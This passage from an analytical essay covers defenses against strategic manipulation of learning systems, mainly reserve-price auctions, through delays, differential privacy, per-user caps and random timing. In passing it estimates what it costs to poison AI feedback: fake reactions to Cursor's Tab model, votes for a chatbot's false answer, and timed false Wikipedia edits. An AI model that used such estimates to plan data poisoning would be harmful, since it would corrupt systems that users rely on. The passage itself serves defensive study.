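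*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) applies this kind of defense to a seller that offers one item a day. One bidder bids each day and may return on other days. The seller keeps a running total of what each possible price would have earned, adds random noise to the totals, and posts the price with the highest noisy total.

Huang and colleagues add noise to the totals for blocks of days, then combine blocks to get each running total. The total for the first 14 days, for example, combines the blocks for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid affects every later running total but appears in only a few blocks, so this takes less noise than adding it to each day's running totals separately.

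Differential privacy alone doesn't solve the problem, because its guarantee covers a change to one record while the others stay the same. A bidder who lies today will see different prices and may change its later bids as well. Huang and colleagues assume that bidders see only the auctions they take part in, so a lie can't change how other bidders plan to bid. They then prove a slightly stronger form of privacy that allows for changes in the liar's own later bids.

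Second, a bidder can sometimes lie about its value without losing anything. If today's price is 0.5, a bidder with a value of 0.4 won't buy whether it bids 0.4 or 0.1. The seller therefore posts a random price on some days, so that a bidder who bids far from its true value may miss a purchase it wanted or make one it didn't.

The resulting guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose the seller uses prices in steps of 0.1 and wants an average loss of about 0.1. If each bidder appears at most 100 times, ε has to be about 0.0000025, and the seller then needs about a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the target loss takes 16 times as many rounds.

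The method is even more demanding in auctions with several bidders, because the seller must offer many copies of the item at once, a restriction that Drutsa also notes. With 100 bidders and the same target, the formula gives about 10,000 copies per round, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### Caps on each user's weight

The privacy result depends on how often any one bidder appears. If each bidder can appear 1,000 times instead of 100, the seller needs ten times as many rounds. A developer can limit this by counting only a fixed number of records from each user.

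Capping a manipulator's share of the bids limits how far it can lower the price. Suppose the seller picks the price that would have earned the most from past bids, and all honest bids are 0.8. A manipulator that supplies a share *s* of the bids can lower the price to 0.8 × (1 − *s*), which is 0.79 with 1% of the bids and 0.72 with 10%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* proves that for several types of bid distribution, the effect of a fixed number of false bids shrinks to zero as the total number of bids grows. A small share can still matter if several prices would earn almost the same revenue, because a few bids can then determine which one the seller picks.

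Caps protect common situations better than rare ones. In the earlier example from Cursor's Tab model, if the developer counted only one reaction per user, the attacker would need about 62,500 accounts for a suggestion that comes up a million times, but only seven for one that comes up 100 times.

A developer can make rare situations less vulnerable by pooling them with others. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's 2014 paper describes pooling as a common solution in advertising, but one that can lead to large estimation errors and a poor reserve price. For example, if half of a seller's ad spaces are worth 0.8 and half are worth 0.2, the seller can earn an average of 0.5 per space with separate prices but at most 0.4 with a single price.

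The same paper describes a precaution that Ostrovsky and Schwarz took in a large field experiment at Yahoo, which showed that better reserve prices can raise revenue substantially. They dropped the highest bid from each auction before estimating what advertisers would pay, but they did not formally analyze how this affected the advertisers' incentives.

### Unpredictable update times

A developer might also keep its update times secret or randomize them. Haghtalab and colleagues list random delays as an open question, along with delays that release information out of order. Golrezaei and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method with random explore rounds, but the method updates on a fixed schedule.

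Randomizing the delay raises Haghtalab and colleagues' bound on the gain from a lie if the average delay stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fixed delay of 66 rounds gives a bound of just under 0.01. If the delay is equally likely to be any whole number of rounds from 1 to 131, the average is still 66, but the bound rises to about 0.69. This happens because short delays increase an impatient optimizer's potential gain far more than long delays reduce it.

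Random timing is more useful against an attacker who has to act at a particular moment. In the earlier Wikipedia example, hiding the snapshot schedule would cut each false edit's chance of success to about 1 in 2,000. An attacker who made 2,000 separate attempts would still have about a 63% chance of at least one success, although editors would probably notice long before then.

### False accounts and coordinated groups

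Most of these guarantees assume that each account acts only in its own interest. Someone with 50 accounts, or a group of 50 buyers who cooperate, can have one account take a loss while all 50 benefit. How much this matters depends on the defense.

| Defense | Fully patient opponent | 50 accounts under one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | No protection | Needs 37 more rounds of delay if γ is 0.9 |
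| Pricing from others' bids | Proven protection if buyers are alike | The owner can use some accounts to lower the price for others |
| Differential privacy | Proven protection if each bidder appears rarely | Needs about 50 times as many rounds |
| Cap on each user's weight | Limits each update | Up to 50 times the influence |

A delay still works well because the group's benefit is at most 50 times as large, while each extra round of waiting reduces it by 10%. Haghtalab and colleagues also note that their bound holds even if the opponent changes, as long as every participant discounts the future. An attacker therefore gains nothing by replacing one account with another.

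An owner with several accounts can also undermine the privacy guarantee. Huang and colleagues assume that bidders can't see auctions they didn't take part in, but the owner can see every auction that any of its accounts entered. If those accounts enter a fixed share of all rounds, the guarantee no longer holds for a patient owner.

Independent buyers are harder to coordinate than accounts with one owner. When a seller sets each buyer's price from the other buyers' bids, each member of a group wants the rest to bid low but gains nothing by bidding low itself. The group therefore has to enforce its agreement, and competing bids from outsiders can still push prices back up.

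Delays and privacy also depend on the liar losing something by lying. A buyer who refuses a good price loses a purchase, so reducing the later reward can make the lie unprofitable. A person who votes for a chatbot's false answer loses only a few seconds, so even a small, distant reward may be enough to motivate the vote, especially if the person wants to do damage and doesn't mind waiting.

### The cost of a slow repair

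A delay holds back honest evidence along with false evidence. Suppose an opponent finds a flaw that makes the learner lose 0.05 points per round. If the learner can fix the flaw as soon as it receives the data, it loses 3.3 points over a 66-round delay and 45.9 points over the 917-round delay for a more patient opponent.

Either loss may be acceptable if the opponent finds only one flaw in a contest of 10,000 rounds. But if the opponent finds a new flaw every 100 rounds, a learner with a 66-round delay is exposed about two-thirds of the time and loses an average of 0.033 per round. With a 917-round delay, about nine flaws are exploitable at once, and the average loss is about 0.46 per round if the losses from each flaw are additive.

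Delaying updates is often worthwhile in pricing. A patient buyer who misleads a seller can take nearly the whole value of every sale, so preventing this can justify correcting smaller mistakes more slowly. In zero-sum games, a delay helps a no-regret learner little, because the learner's regret already limits what an opponent can win by misleading it. The delay mainly gives the opponent longer to exploit each policy, as it did in matching pennies when the learner deployed a new policy only every 100 rounds.

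A developer needs to delay only the changes based on what the learner infers from an opponent's behavior. If its own staff find and confirm a flaw, for example in tests before release, they can fix it immediately without relying on anything the opponent did. This exception helps least when the opponent finds the flaw first, because the developer then has to decide whether the losses are real evidence or bait.
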